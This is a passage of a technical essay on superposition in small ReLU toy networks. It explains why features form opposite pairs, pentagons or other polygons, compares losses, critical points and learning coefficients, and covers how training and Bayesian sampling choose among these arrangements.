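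These pairs probably have a different cause from the toy model's. Sharing a line helps most when features are rare, but Sun and colleagues found that the more often a dictionary entry was active, the closer it came to having an exact opposite. In *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries*, Dorrell (2026) traces such pairs to the dictionary method, using an exactly solvable case in which the data vary along a single line. An entry's activity usually cannot be negative, so a quantity that can be positive or negative may need two entries, one for each sign. The two arrows then represent halves of one variable, so "opposite" can be a fair description in this case.

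Two opposite arrows look the same on a plot whether they represent two independent features or the positive and negative values of a single quantity. The inputs differ, because independent features are sometimes active together, while a single quantity is never positive and negative at once.

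## Why a pentagon, and is five special?

A square is two opposite pairs at right angles, so the argument for pairs explains it. A pentagon contains no opposite pairs, and each of its features interferes with both neighbours, yet training produces a pentagon rather than a square with one feature dropped.

The five arrows spread out evenly for a general reason that has little to do with neural networks. Why there are five is a separate question. That number is less robust than the even spacing, and depends on how sparse the features are and on whether arrow lengths and biases can adjust.

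### Repelling points on a circle

Start in the one-active limit, and suppose that every arrow has length 1 or 0 and every bias is zero. If feature i is active with strength x, output j should be 0 but equals x(W_i · W_j) whenever that is positive. The squared error is then x² ReLU(W_i · W_j)². A dropped feature outputs 0 when it should output x, an error of x². Every error contains the same factor x², so we can leave it out and write the cost as

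H = number of dropped features + Σ_{i≠j} ReLU(W_i · W_j)²

Dividing H by 3n gives the average squared error, because x² averages 1/3 and each feature is active on one input in n.

For a fixed number of arrows, only the sum matters. Elhage and colleagues noticed that minimizing it resembles the Thomson problem of finding how electric charges on a sphere settle when they all repel each other. Here the arrow tips act as the charges, a circle replaces the sphere, and the energy of a pair is cos²θ when the angle θ between the arrows is below 90° and zero otherwise.

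On a sphere, the best arrangement can depend on how quickly the repulsion weakens with distance, but on a circle this hardly matters. Brauchart, Hardin and Saff (2009) give a short proof in *Discrete Energy Asymptotics on a Riemannian circle*, which they trace back to László Fejes Tóth. The proof covers every repulsion that decreases with distance along the circle and is convex, meaning that it falls steeply at first and then more gently.

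The proof compares neighbours first, then second neighbours, and so on. Take N points and measure the arc from each one to the next. The N arcs add up to one full turn, so they average 360°/N, however unevenly the points lie. The arcs from each point to its second neighbour add up to two full turns and average 2 × 360°/N. For a convex function, the average of the values is never below the value at the average. Uneven arcs therefore cost at least as much as equal ones, and equal spacing makes the arcs equal for all neighbours at once. (When an arc is longer than half the circle, the true distance is the other way round. The proof handles this too, because a shorter distance can only increase the repulsion.)

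Cohn and Kumar (2006), in *Universally optimal distribution of points on spheres*, prove a related result under a different condition. They require the repulsion, as a function of squared straight-line distance, to be completely monotonic, meaning that the function is never negative, its slope is never positive, the slope of its slope is never negative, and so on with alternating signs. All inverse power laws, including the electrical one, satisfy this. For every such repulsion, a regular polygon has the lowest energy of any arrangement of the same number of points on the circle.

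### The network's own repulsion

Neither theorem applies to the toy network. The energy cos²θ is convex only above 45°. Below that it is concave, so moving two nearly coincident arrows slightly apart lowers the energy very little. The energy isn't completely monotonic either, because a completely monotonic function cannot reach zero at 90° and stay there. Cohn and Kumar add that each figure needs only a limited number of the sign conditions, but for the pentagon their method still requires four smooth derivatives, and the network's energy has a kink in its first derivative at 90°.

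For five unit arrows, a direct argument completes the proof. Neighbours in a regular pentagon are 72° apart, and cos² 72° is 0.0955. There are five neighbouring pairs and each interferes in both directions, so the total energy is 10 × 0.0955 = 0.955. If two arrows in another arrangement are less than 45° apart, that pair alone contributes more than 2 × cos² 45° = 1, which exceeds the pentagon's total. If all neighbours are at least 45° apart, the energy is convex over the whole range of angles between them, and the averaging proof applies to the neighbours. The regular pentagon is therefore the best arrangement of five unit arrows without biases.

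Even spacing does not always give a lower energy than other arrangements. Three unit arrows have zero energy as long as every angle between them is at least 90°, so an equilateral triangle is no better than an opposite pair with a third arrow perpendicular to it. (Inputs with two active features break this tie slightly in favour of the pair.) With ten unit arrows, even spacing is worse. A regular decagon has an energy of 15, while a pentagon with two arrows at each corner has 13.8. The concave part of the curve causes this. Brauchart and colleagues show that a repulsion that is concave everywhere pushes the points into two clusters at opposite ends of the circle.

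The ReLU affects the spacing of the arrows as well as their number. Without it, the energy of a pair is cos²θ at every angle, so it rises again beyond 90°. The regular pentagon still reaches the linear network's minimum of 7.5, but so does an unevenly spaced arrangement of an equilateral triangle and two perpendicular arrows.

A regular pentagon in a plot is thus weak evidence about how a network works, because many quite different repulsions would have produced the same picture, provided the five features were interchangeable. Shi and colleagues similarly point out that geometric bounds in general limit which arrangements are possible but don't predict which one training will produce. The number of arrows is more informative, because the network could have kept four or six.

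### Counting the cost with unit arrows

Each additional arrow saves the cost of dropping one feature, which is 1 on this scale, and adds interference.

- A square has no positive interference. It drops n − 4 features, so its total cost is n − 4.
- A pentagon drops n − 5 features and has interference of 0.955, which gives n − 4.05.
- In a hexagon, neighbours are 60° apart. Six neighbouring pairs leak in both directions, at cos² 60° = 0.25 each time, so the interference is 12 × 0.25 = 3 and the total is n − 3.

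Five arrows give the lowest total loss, but only by a small margin. The fifth arrow removes a loss of 1 and adds 0.955, a net reduction of less than 5% of the loss from leaving out one feature. A sixth would remove 1 and add 2.05, raising the total by 1.05.

This is roughly the standard explanation of the pentagon. Henighan and colleagues, whose networks represented five of 10,000 features when trained on plenty of data, refer readers to a notebook for the intuition. Jain (2025), in *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, retells the notebook's argument, which adds the loss from ignored features to the loss from represented ones, counting interference only between nearest neighbours. The total is lowest when five features are represented. Jain adds that the derivation makes simplifying assumptions and that trained networks do not always match it.

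The margin is only 0.045, so the assumptions matter a lot. The most important are that every arrow has length 1 and every bias is zero. Neither holds in trained networks. Jain trained networks with six features and two hidden numbers, each feature active with probability 0.057, and measured the overall size of W, which is the square root of the sum of the squared arrow lengths. Five arrows of length 1 would give 2.24. The size levelled off at about 2.5 in networks with pentagons and about 3 in those with hexagons, so their arrows were longer than 1.

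### Letting lengths and biases adjust

Chen and colleagues derived the exact loss in the one-active limit for any lengths, angles and biases. On the scale used here, it has a simple form for a regular polygon with negative biases. Let a be the dot product of two neighbouring arrows and b the bias. A leak from one neighbour to the other then costs

(a + b)³ / a

if a + b is positive, and nothing otherwise. The bias reduces this leak, but it also distorts the feature's own output, and the loss has a second term for that distortion.

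The best pentagon has arrows of length 1.170 and biases of −0.282, so a = 0.423. Each leak costs 0.141³/0.423 = 0.0066, and the ten leaks together cost 0.066. The distortion of the features' own outputs costs 0.034 each, or 0.171 in all. The sum is 0.237, a quarter of the 0.955 that the unit pentagon costs. (The length formula that Elhage and colleagues print doesn't match the exact length even with the sign of the bias reversed, which gives 1.39.)

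More crowded figures benefit even more from the extra freedom. The fourth column below gives totals converted from Chen and colleagues' losses. For the hexagon, for example, they report a loss of 0.867 from interference and distortion, and adding n − 6 for the dropped features gives a total of n − 5.13.

| Figure | Total with unit arrows, no bias | Cost per kept feature, best length and bias | Total with best length and bias | Input strength needed for any output |
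|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square | n − 4 | 0 | n − 4 | 0 |
| Pentagon | n − 4.05 | 0.05 | n − 4.76 | 0.21 |
| Hexagon | n − 3 | 0.14 | n − 5.13 | 0.35 |
| Heptagon | n − 1.56 | 0.25 | n − 5.25 | 0.46 |
| Octagon | n | 0.35 | n − 5.23 | 0.54 |

In the limit of extreme sparsity, where the argument for five is supposed to apply best, the pentagon is the best of these when there are five features, since there is no sixth to add. With six features, the hexagon's loss is 30% lower than the pentagon's. With seven or more, the heptagon has the lowest total loss.

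The totals reflect a trade-off between how many features are kept and how accurately each is reproduced. A heptagon keeps seven features and reproduces each with a quarter of the error of a dropped feature, so it saves 7 × 0.75 = 5.25 in error. An octagon keeps one more feature but saves less on each, for a total of 5.23. The last column shows that accuracy is lost on weakly active features. In a heptagon, a feature active at less than 46% of full strength produces no output.

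Outputting the average value, 1/(2n), for each dropped feature lowers that feature's loss from 1 to 1 − 3/(4n), which slightly favors dropping features. At n = 7, this shrinks the heptagon's lead over the hexagon from 0.12 to 0.01, so the two are practically tied, but the lead widens again as n grows. The octagon is always worse than the heptagon, because its eighth arrow adds 1.02 to the loss and removes at most 1.

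The table stops at eight because regular polygons are less often solutions beyond that size. Chen and colleagues checked every size from 9 to 203 that is not a multiple of four and found no length and negative bias that would make the polygon stationary, meaning that small changes to the weights leave the loss unchanged to first order. They did find solutions for multiples of four. One of their two for twelve arrows has length 1.033 and bias −0.467. Putting these values into the loss formula gives a total of n − 4.95, which is worse than the heptagon but better than the pentagon.

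These totals don't cover irregular figures. An arrangement with uneven gaps, or with arrows of different lengths, might have a total below n − 5.25 when many features are available. The comparison shows that the pentagon is not the best figure in this limit when n is above five, but it doesn't show which figure is.

### Why there is a limit at all

The ceiling of about seven arrows comes from the assumption that active features take values spread evenly between 0 and 1. A bias subtracts the same amount from a weak signal as from a strong one, so a bias large enough to suppress the leak from a strong neighbour also suppresses a weak signal from the feature itself.

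Suppose instead that an active feature always has the value 1. Then a polygon with any number of arrows k can be perfect in the one-active limit. The squared length l² and the bias b have to satisfy two conditions:

l² + b = 1

l² cos(360°/k) + b = 0

The first condition makes the active feature's output exactly 1, and the second makes its neighbours' outputs exactly 0. Features farther away receive even less and also stay at 0. Both conditions hold if l² = 1/(1 − cos(360°/k)). A pentagon needs arrows of length 1.20, and a figure with 100 arrows needs length 22.5 and a bias of about −506. Henighan and colleagues apply the same idea to polygons whose corners are training examples of equal size, and note that only numerical precision limits the number of examples.

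The number of features that two hidden numbers can represent therefore depends on how much the strength of an active feature varies, and is not fixed at five or seven. When more than one feature can be active at once, it also depends on how often features are active together.

### Inputs with several active features

For features that are active independently with probability p, Elhage and colleagues split the loss by the number of active features:

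L = (1 − p)ⁿ L_0 + p(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ L_1 + p²(1 − p)ⁿ⁻² L_2 + … + pⁿ L_n

Here L_k is the sum of the average losses over all sets of k active features. L_0 penalises only positive biases, L_1 is the one-active loss, and the later terms include collisions between active features. As p falls, these later terms shrink much faster than L_1, which is why the one-active limit is useful.

Collisions cause more errors in polygons with more features. In a square, two of the six possible pairs of features cancel, and the other four don't interfere. In a pentagon, five of the ten pairs are 144° apart and activate the feature between them. In a hexagon, nine of the fifteen pairs cause errors. Three are opposite and cancel, and six are 120° apart and add up exactly to the feature between them (W_1 + W_3 = W_2).

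With five features, we can compare a pentagon with a square that drops the fifth feature. For each shape, we use the weights that are best in the limit where only one feature is active at a time, sum the squared error over the outputs, and average it over all feature strengths.

| Active features | Pentagon | Square with one feature dropped |
|---|---|---|
| One | 0.016 | 0.067 |
| Two | 0.245 | 0.200 |

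The pentagon is four times as accurate as the square when one feature is active and about a fifth less accurate when two are. At p = 0.05, inputs with two active features are a tenth as common as those with one, so the pentagon's overall loss is about half the square's. At p = 0.2, the two shapes have about the same loss, because 6% of inputs have three or more active features, which raise the pentagon's loss further. This fits Elhage and colleagues' plots, which show four arrows at p = 0.2 and five at p = 0.1, although their features also differed in importance.

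The hexagon's advantage over the pentagon disappears at a much lower probability. With six features, the hexagon's loss is about a fifth lower at p = 0.01, but the two losses are roughly equal at p = 0.05. Additional dropped features would not move this crossing, since they add the same amount to both losses. Adapting the weights to each p would move it somewhat. Jain's networks, at p = 0.057, were close to the crossing, which may help explain why some ended as pentagons and others as hexagons, depending on the random seed and the training method.

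For equally important features, the pentagon is the best regular figure when each feature is active with a probability p between roughly 0.05 and 0.2. The network does better with more arrows when features are rarer, and with fewer when they are more common. Many experiments use p = 0.1 or p = 0.05, which are inside this range or at its edge, so they make five look more special than it is.

Guo and colleagues find the same trade-off in much wider networks, where the arrows form no recognisable polygon. They gave networks 10,000 identical features, with 50 active on average. In narrow networks, some arrows had lengths near zero and the rest had lengths around 1. The loss from a dropped feature grows in proportion to the number of active features, while the loss from a represented one grows roughly with the square of that number and shrinks as the hidden layer gets wider. Dropping some features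 is therefore worthwhile until the hidden layer reaches a width roughly proportional to k log(n/k), where n is the total number of features and k is the average number active. Here too, the number of features that fit depends on sparsity and is not a fixed number per dimension.

### Changing how often one feature is active

The comparisons so far treat all features alike. Elhage and colleagues varied how often one feature was active, training networks with n = 5, m = 2 and equally important features, in which the other four were each active with probability 0.05.

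When all five features were equally likely to be active, the network learned a regular pentagon. When the fifth feature was active more often, the other arrows moved away from its arrow, and when it was active less often, they moved towards it. In both cases the figure stretched but remained a pentagon.

The energy picture explains why a rare feature's neighbours sit closer to it. Feature i leaks into feature j only when i is active, and j leaks into i only when j is active, so a pair's energy is proportional to the sum of their two probabilities. A rare feature lowers this sum for every pair it belongs to, so moving closer to it adds less energy. With unit arrows and no biases, halving the fifth feature's probability narrows the gaps on either side of it from 72° to about 68°, and doubling it widens them to about 77°.

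Once the fifth feature became rare enough, its arrow shrank to zero and the pentagon's other four arrows formed two opposite pairs. Dropping a feature adds less error the rarer that feature is, but interference in the pentagon adds error to the other four features however rare the fifth becomes.

The losses with one feature active give a rough idea of where this should happen. Each feature in the best regular pentagon adds a loss of 0.047. If the fifth is active q times as often as the others, the pentagon's loss is 4 × 0.047 + 0.047q, and the loss for two pairs with the fifth feature dropped is q. The pairs have the lower loss when q falls below 0.2. Collisions at p = 0.05 favour the pairs and raise this threshold to about a third, where the fifth feature is active with a probability of about 0.017. The real threshold should be somewhat lower, since a stretched pentagon has a lower loss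 than a regular one.

Elhage and colleagues also saw that the change was a jump. Training in two dimensions often stopped at a worse arrangement, so they had examples of both the pentagon and the two pairs on either side of the threshold. When they plotted the losses of these solutions against the fifth feature's probability, the points fell on two curves, one for each arrangement. The lowest loss switches from one curve to the other where they cross, which makes this a first-order transition like the one between dropping a feature and storing an opposite pair. This is better evidence for a jump than a theoretical map of a few fixed candidates, because the networks were free to learn intermediate shapes.

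## Does training find the best shape?

Training often doesn't find the best shape. With six features in two dimensions and extremely sparse inputs, a hexagon has a lower loss than a pentagon, yet many training runs stop at a pentagon and some stop at a square. Gradient descent uses only the slope of the loss at the current weights. If no small change to the weights lowers the loss, training stops there, even when a very different arrangement would have a much lower loss.

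### Plateaus and critical points

The smallest example is one feature stored in one hidden number, with weight w and no bias. The network returns w²x, so the loss is proportional to (1 − w²)², whose slope is −4w(1 − w²). The slope is zero at w = 1, where the network returns the feature perfectly, and at w = 0, where the feature has no arrow. Both are critical points, meaning settings of the weights at which the slope is zero in every direction.

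If w starts at exactly 0, it never changes. If it starts at 0.01, it grows slowly at first, because the slope of the loss near 0 is roughly proportional to w. With a step size of 0.01, the first 50 steps reduce the loss by about 1% and the next 90 reduce it by about 95%. A graph of the loss during training therefore shows a plateau followed by a sudden drop.

A plateau suggests that the weights are near a critical point, but it doesn't show which kind. At a saddle point, the loss falls in some directions and rises in others, so training usually escapes eventually. At a local minimum, the loss rises or stays level in every direction, so small downhill steps can't leave it. But each training step uses a small random batch of inputs, and this randomness can occasionally carry the weights over a low barrier.

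### The known critical points for six features

Chen and colleagues proved that regular polygons with four to eight arrows are critical points in the one-active limit, provided there are at least that many features. They describe each critical point by three numbers: the number of corners, the number of dropped features whose bias equals their average value of 1/(2n), and the number of dead arrows, which they have found only in squares.

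For n = 6 this gives 18 families: 15 kinds of square, two kinds of pentagon and the hexagon. The list may be incomplete. The table shows the four most relevant families, with a measure of complexity explained below.

| Arrangement | Loss | Local learning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| Hexagon | 0.0482 | 8.5 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias 1/12 | 0.0618 | 8.5 |
| Pentagon, sixth bias negative | 0.0687 | 7 |
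| Square, other two biases negative | 0.1111 | about 5.3 (estimate) |

The hexagon has a lower loss, but Chen and colleagues' calculations show that both pentagons are local minima, so gradient descent has no downhill path from either one to the hexagon. When the sixth bias is negative, as in the ordinary pentagon, small changes to the sixth feature's arrow and bias don't affect the loss. When the sixth bias is 1/12, only rotating the whole figure leaves the loss unchanged.

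### Counting the ways to change a network

The local learning coefficient measures how tightly the loss constrains the weights near a critical point. In the simplest cases, it is half the number of independent directions in which the loss rises.

A network with n = 6 and m = 2 has 12 weights and six biases, so its parameters can move in 18 directions. At the hexagon, only rotating the figure leaves the loss unchanged. The loss rises in the other 17 directions, and the coefficient is half of 17, or 8.5. The ordinary pentagon has three more directions that leave the loss unchanged, two for the sixth arrow and one for its bias, which leaves 14 and a coefficient of 7. If the sixth bias is instead 1/12, changing it or giving the sixth arrow any length raises the loss, so the coefficient returns to 8.5.

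The factor of a half comes from measuring volume. If the loss rises quadratically in d directions, parameters whose loss is within a small amount ε of the critical value lie within a distance proportional to √ε in each of those directions, so their volume is proportional to ε^(d/2). The coefficient is this exponent. If the loss is flatter than quadratic in some direction, the exponent is smaller and can't be found by counting directions.

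A low coefficient therefore means that many nearby settings work almost equally well. Chen and colleagues treat an arrangement with a low coefficient as simpler because it takes less information to specify. The examples above fit this, since a pentagon with a sixth feature that can be almost anything needs fewer exact values than a hexagon.

### More data favour the hexagon

Training produces one set of weights. Bayesian statistics assigns a probability to every possible set, given a sample of data and a prior (the probability of each set before seeing any data). Sets that fit the sample better get exponentially more probability. But the total probability of an arrangement such as the pentagon also depends on how many nearby sets fit almost as well.

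For a sample of N inputs, the following approximation combines the two effects:

F = N × loss + λ log N + c

Here λ is the local learning coefficient and log is the natural logarithm. The arrangement with the lowest F is the most probable. The constant c comes mainly from the prior. Chen and colleagues used a prior that favours small weights and biases, which gives c = 3.62 for the pentagon and 6.38 for the hexagon.

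| Inputs N | Pentagon: N × loss | Pentagon: other terms | Pentagon: F | Hexagon: N × loss | Hexagon: other terms | Hexagon: F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 20.6 | 43.6 | 64.2 | 14.5 | 54.9 | 69.3 |
| 600 | 41.2 | 48.4 | 89.6 | 28.9 | 60.8 | 89.7 |
| 1,000 | 68.7 | 52.0 | 120.7 | 48.2 | 65.1 | 113.3 |

With 300 inputs, the pentagon's simplicity outweighs its worse fit. The cost of a bad fit grows in proportion to N, while the cost of complexity grows only with its logarithm, so the hexagon must win eventually. The two values of F cross at N = 601. (This treats the squared error itself as the exponent of the probability. The probability model printed in the paper halves the error, which would move the crossing to about 1,300, so the experiments presumably used the full error.)

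To test the prediction, Chen and colleagues sampled networks according to their Bayesian probability. For each dataset size they generated ten datasets, and for each dataset they ran six chains, which are random walks through the space of weights that visit likely settings more often. They then classified 3,000 networks per dataset by counting the outermost arrow tips and the positive biases. The most common shape changed from pentagon to hexagon between 600 and 700 inputs, close to the prediction. Below 400 inputs the classification was unreliable because many networks were not close to any known critical point.

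Random sampling also gets stuck, although in theory it would escape given unlimited time. *Phase Transitions in Attention*, a 2026 paper on a different kind of network, notes that training without noise can remain in a local minimum forever, while Bayesian sampling with noise cannot. The paper gets the two methods to agree by discarding the training runs that got stuck. But with 4,000 inputs, most of Chen and colleagues' sampling chains started at a pentagon with a positive sixth bias and rarely left it, although the hexagon was by then far more probable. Only one of those chains found the hexagon.

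### What gradient training did

Chen and colleagues also trained networks with six features by gradient descent, on 1,000 inputs in batches of 20, for 225,000 steps. They started each network as a square plus a little random noise, so that it would pass through high-loss arrangements and the jumps would be easier to see. In a second experiment they started 400 runs from networks drawn at random from the Bayesian distribution for 100 inputs. In both experiments the plateaus in the loss matched the known critical points.

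Four sequences of plateaus appeared. The table gives the number of working arrows at each plateau and the loss according to the exact formula.

| First plateau | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 arrow, 0.264 | 2 arrows, 0.215 | 3 arrows, 0.167 | |
| 1 arrow, 0.271 | 2 arrows, 0.222 | | |
| 2 arrows, 0.208 | 3 arrows, 0.160 | Square, 0.111 | |
| 3 arrows, 0.153 | Square, 0.104 | Pentagon, 0.0687 | Pentagon with sixth bias 1/12, 0.0618 |

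Every jump adds one working arrow, except the last jump in the fourth row. With each added arrow, the number of dropped features with a positive bias falls by one, which suggests that the new arrow belongs to one of those features. A dropped feature whose bias is negative enough can't gain a working arrow this way. Its output is zero for every input, so the ReLU passes no gradient back to its bias, and the bias doesn't change.

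The biases at the first plateau therefore limit how far a run can get. In the first row, one feature has a working arrow, two have positive biases and three are dead. The run ends with three working arrows and no positive biases. In the final jump in the fourth row, however, the sixth bias changes from negative to positive, so some input must still have activated the sixth output.

Of the runs from 30 random seeds, the paper's appendix shows seven, which Chen and colleagues describe as all those with a jump. Three ended at a pentagon, two at a complete square and two at a square with dead arrows. None reached the hexagon, even though 1,000 inputs are enough to make it the most probable arrangement in the Bayesian calculation. The worst of the seven finished with a loss of 0.222, more than four times the hexagon's.

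Chen and colleagues say that a pentagon may still change into a hexagon during training, with a low probability at each step. Since both pentagons are local minima, only the randomness of the batches could cause the change. The runs in the experiment started near squares, so they don't show that gradient descent never produces hexagons. A network with a different start could form a hexagon without first becoming a pentagon.

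### Do training jumps have Bayesian counterparts?

In these runs the loss fell in steps while the estimated learning coefficient rose in steps, a pattern Chen and colleagues call "opposing staircases". Training seemed to move from simple arrangements with high losses to complex ones with low losses, as the Bayesian distribution does when the sample grows.

Their Bayesian antecedent hypothesis is that whenever training jumps from one arrangement to another, the Bayesian distribution makes the same change at some sample size. The hypothesis allows for Bayesian changes that don't occur in training, so the missing step from pentagon to hexagon doesn't contradict it. For most of the jumps they observed, the formula for F predicted a matching Bayesian change. The calculation was inconclusive for the first jump in each of the first two rows of the table, because the predicted change came at sample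 sizes too small for the formula to be reliable.

The coefficient estimates are also not fully reliable. The estimation method starts from the current weights and explores nearby weights at random, and near a high-loss critical point it can move to a plateau with lower loss. When this happened, some estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true coefficient at such a point. With more careful settings, the method gave 7.7 for the ordinary pentagon, 9.0 for the hexagon and 9.9 for the pentagon with a positive bias. The last two should both be 8.5.

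Later work has not settled the hypothesis. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) proposes that the learning coefficient governs how gradient descent with random batches spreads through the space of weights over long training, which would give the two kinds of learning a common basis. The theory does not yet cover Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the hypothesis to systems that learn from rewards, and predicts sudden improvements along with a rising learning coefficient.

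In a run with Adam, by contrast, the estimated coefficient fell. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, trained a network with n = 6, m = 2 and p = 0.001, giving each feature 0.85 times the importance of the one before. By the main jump, near step 250, the coefficient had dropped from 0.243 to 0.075. The hypothesis concerns jumps between critical points, and random starting weights are not a critical point, so this result doesn't contradict it. But it does mean that a rising coefficient is not a general sign of progress in training.

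### Starting weights and optimisers

In *Feature Geometry in Toy Models*, Jain trained networks from ordinary random weights. Some ended with their features in a pentagon and others in a hexagon. In one run that ended with a pentagon, Jain tracked each feature's error and gradient. Two features had small gradients from the start. One was already close to its best position, but the other had a high error throughout, and the network never learned it.

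Jain then repeated the pentagon run with one change, replacing the unlearned feature's starting weights with those the same feature had in a hexagon run. This time training produced a hexagon. The other five features had the same starting weights both times, so the starting weights of that one feature determined the shape. The test used one pair of seeds, so it doesn't show how often such a replacement works.

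Jain concluded that the unlearned feature was stuck at a saddle point. Chen and colleagues' analysis suggests a flat-bottomed minimum instead, at least if the feature's bias was negative and its arrow short. The difference matters because longer training can eventually leave a saddle point but not a flat surface, where the gradient is zero. Jain's inputs sometimes contained several active features, a case the analysis excludes, so the surface may have had a very slight slope.

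The training method mattered too. In Jain's experiments, plain gradient descent left features unlearned and never produced superposition, whatever the settings. Adam and the similar methods AdamW and RMSProp all produced it, but the same seed could give a hexagon with one and a pentagon with another. Plain gradient descent can produce superposition, since Chen and colleagues reached pentagons with it, but their networks started near a square and every input had an active feature. Sparse inputs and small starting weights both make gradients small, and methods like Adam compensate by enlarging the steps.

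How closely a network's starting weights resemble the best solution may be a poor guide to its final shape. *Teacher Geometry Shapes Learnability in Teacher-Student Networks* (2026) studies a different kind of small network, in which a "student" learns to copy the outputs of a "teacher" with known weights. Students whose starting weights more closely resembled the teacher's were more likely to find the best solution, but for one common type of local minimum, similarity predicted the outcome no better than chance.

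### Two dimensions are harder than three

Elhage and colleagues warn anyone repeating their experiments that networks with two hidden dimensions are much harder to train well than networks with three. They don't explain why, but a likely reason is that arrows in a plane block each other's movement. In three dimensions, an arrow can go around its neighbour to reach a gap on the far side, but in a plane it must either rotate through the neighbour's direction or shrink to nothing and grow again. When two unit arrows coincide and the biases are zero, the interference between them adds twice as much loss as dropping a feature.

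Elhage and colleagues followed one three-dimensional case through training, with six features in two sets of three. The features in each set were always active together. The network first learned something close to the linear solution, then rearranged its arrows in distinct stages that were visible in the loss. The arrows ended up as an octahedron, made of three perpendicular opposite pairs. Other runs took different routes, and some went directly to an antiprism, which is two triangles facing each other with a twist. Elhage and colleagues presume that the route depends on which figure the arrows are closest to when the previous stage ends. They describe the octahedron as a strong attractor, so in this case different routes could lead to the same shape.

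Networks with many features also change in jumps. Elhage and colleagues recorded every feature's dimensionality D_i during a run in which all features ended in opposite pairs. The dimensionality of some features jumped, and some features swapped places. The loss dropped at the same moments, slightly at the first jump and more at the second. The researchers suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many such jumps, each too small to see.

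Smooth loss curves do occur in related models with superposition. In *Superposition unifies power-law training dynamics*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that the loss of student networks fell roughly in inverse proportion to training time once the networks had to use superposition. Many small jumps could produce such a curve, but we can't tell from its shape alone whether they did.

### What a single run can tell you

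A plot from one training run shows the shape that run ended with, but not whether that shape is the best one, or even a common one.

Guo and colleagues checked that the loss of a network with 10,000 features and 200 hidden dimensions had levelled off, and that training for 50,000 steps didn't change their results. This is good evidence that training had finished, but not that it had found the best shape, because a network stuck at a pentagon would give the same results on both checks. They also repeated the run from different starting weights, using ten seeds for several settings, which is a better check.

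The values of D_i add up to the number of hidden dimensions for a square, a pentagon and a hexagon alike, so their sum also cannot show that training has found the best shape. Ivanov and colleagues only hypothesize that the regular arrangements they describe remain stable during training, and a stable arrangement could still be worse than another.

The usual remedy, keeping the best of several runs, works only if there are enough runs. If one run in ten finds the best shape, there is a 35% chance that ten runs will all miss it, and it takes 44 runs to reduce that chance to 1%. For some small networks that also had a ReLU in the hidden layer, Elhage and colleagues trained 1,000 copies for each plot. It therefore helps to publish the loss, the number of runs and how many ended in each shape. The worse runs also show which other arrangements training can get stuck in.

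Where an exact loss is known, a single run can sometimes be enough to tell whether training found the best shape. With four features in the one-active limit, a square has a loss of zero, so nothing can improve on it. With six features, a run that ends with a loss of 0.0687 has found a pentagon, which is worse than the hexagon's 0.0482. The hexagon has the lowest loss of the known critical points, but nobody has proved that it is the best possible arrangement.

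## What if the training data are few?

Most of the networks described so far were trained on an almost unlimited supply of inputs. With only a few inputs, a network can also lower its loss by memorising them. Henighan and colleagues trained the ReLU output model on datasets of different sizes and found that small datasets produce regular polygons too, but with training examples rather than features at the corners.

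### Polygons of training examples

Henighan and colleagues used inputs with n = 10,000 equally important features, each zero with probability 0.999, so an input had ten active features on average. They rescaled every input to length 1 and compressed it into m = 2 hidden numbers. They varied T, the number of training examples, from a handful to many thousands.

Each network has two plots. One shows the columns of W, as before. The other shows the hidden-layer vector of each training example, h_i = WX_i, where X_i is example i.

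| Training examples | Feature arrows (columns of W) | Hidden positions of the examples |
|---|---|---|
| Few | Disordered scatter | Regular polygon with T corners |
| Middle range | Disordered | Disordered |
| Many | Pentagon of five features, the other 9,995 nearly ignored | Most near the centre, the rest along the pentagon's arrows |

The last row is the familiar case, in which memorising is no longer practical and the network represents a few features well. (For features this rare, the earlier loss calculation favours seven arrows over five, so training may have stopped short of the best shape.)

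Henighan and colleagues chose this set-up to get the most extreme version of the effect. The extreme sparsity matters because it makes the examples nearly perpendicular to each other. Two inputs that each have ten active features out of 10,000 share a feature only about 1% of the time.

### Why any number of examples fits

Suppose that no two training examples share an active feature. Place the examples at points h_1, …, h_T on a circle of radius l, and set

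W = Σ_j h_j X_jᵀ

The examples are perpendicular and have length 1, so WX_i is exactly h_i. Now take a feature k that is active in example j, with value X_jk, and give it the bias b_k = −(l² − 1)X_jk. When the input is example i, the output for this feature, before the ReLU, is

X_jk (h_j · h_i − l² + 1)

If i = j, this equals X_jk, which is correct. For any other example, the output should be zero, and the ReLU makes it zero if l²(1 − cos θ) is at least 1, where θ is the angle between the two examples. The same condition applies to features that always have strength 1 when active, so a large enough radius satisfies it for any number of corners.

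The narrowest gap between neighbouring vectors determines how large the radius has to be. Even spacing makes that gap as wide as possible, so the vectors can be as short as possible. Training used weight decay, which shrinks the weights a little at every step and so favours the regular polygon over an uneven one that fits the data equally well.

A circle has room for every example because none of its points lies inside the shape formed by the others. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) explains the opposite case for language models, which score every word in their vocabulary and often choose the one with the highest score. If the scores have no biases, a word whose vector lies inside the shape spanned by the other words' vectors can never get the highest score.

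Results on classifiers also support even spacing. *Generalized Neural Collapse for a Large Number of Classes* (Jiang, Qu and colleagues, 2023) proves that the best-separated arrangement of any number of classes on a circle is evenly spaced. It also notes that some training methods treat each example as its own class. *Beyond Neural Collapse* (Tan, Gai and Zhang, 2026) proves that a regular polygon is the only optimum in the plane for a common classification loss, whatever the number of classes.

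The construction also explains why the feature arrows look disordered. Column k of W is X_jk h_j, so the arrows of all the features in one example point towards the same corner, and their lengths depend on the features' values. With 30 examples, there are about 300 arrows of many lengths in 30 directions. The other 9,700 features never occur in the training data, so their arrows stay close to their small random starting values.

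Training doesn't always produce the polygon. Henighan and colleagues sometimes found the examples on two circles of different sizes, with wide gaps between neighbouring points on different circles. The gaps are necessary because a longer vector can interfere strongly with a shorter one. If the inner circle has 90% of the outer one's radius, neighbours on different circles must be more than 26° apart, or the outer example activates the inner one's features more strongly than the inner example does. In a regular 30-gon, neighbours are only 12° apart.

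### How much of a dimension an example gets

The feature dimensionality D_i, a feature's share of a hidden dimension, has a direct counterpart for examples. Henighan and colleagues replace the feature arrows with the examples' hidden vectors:

D(X_i) = ‖h_i‖² / Σ_j (ĥ_i · h_j)²

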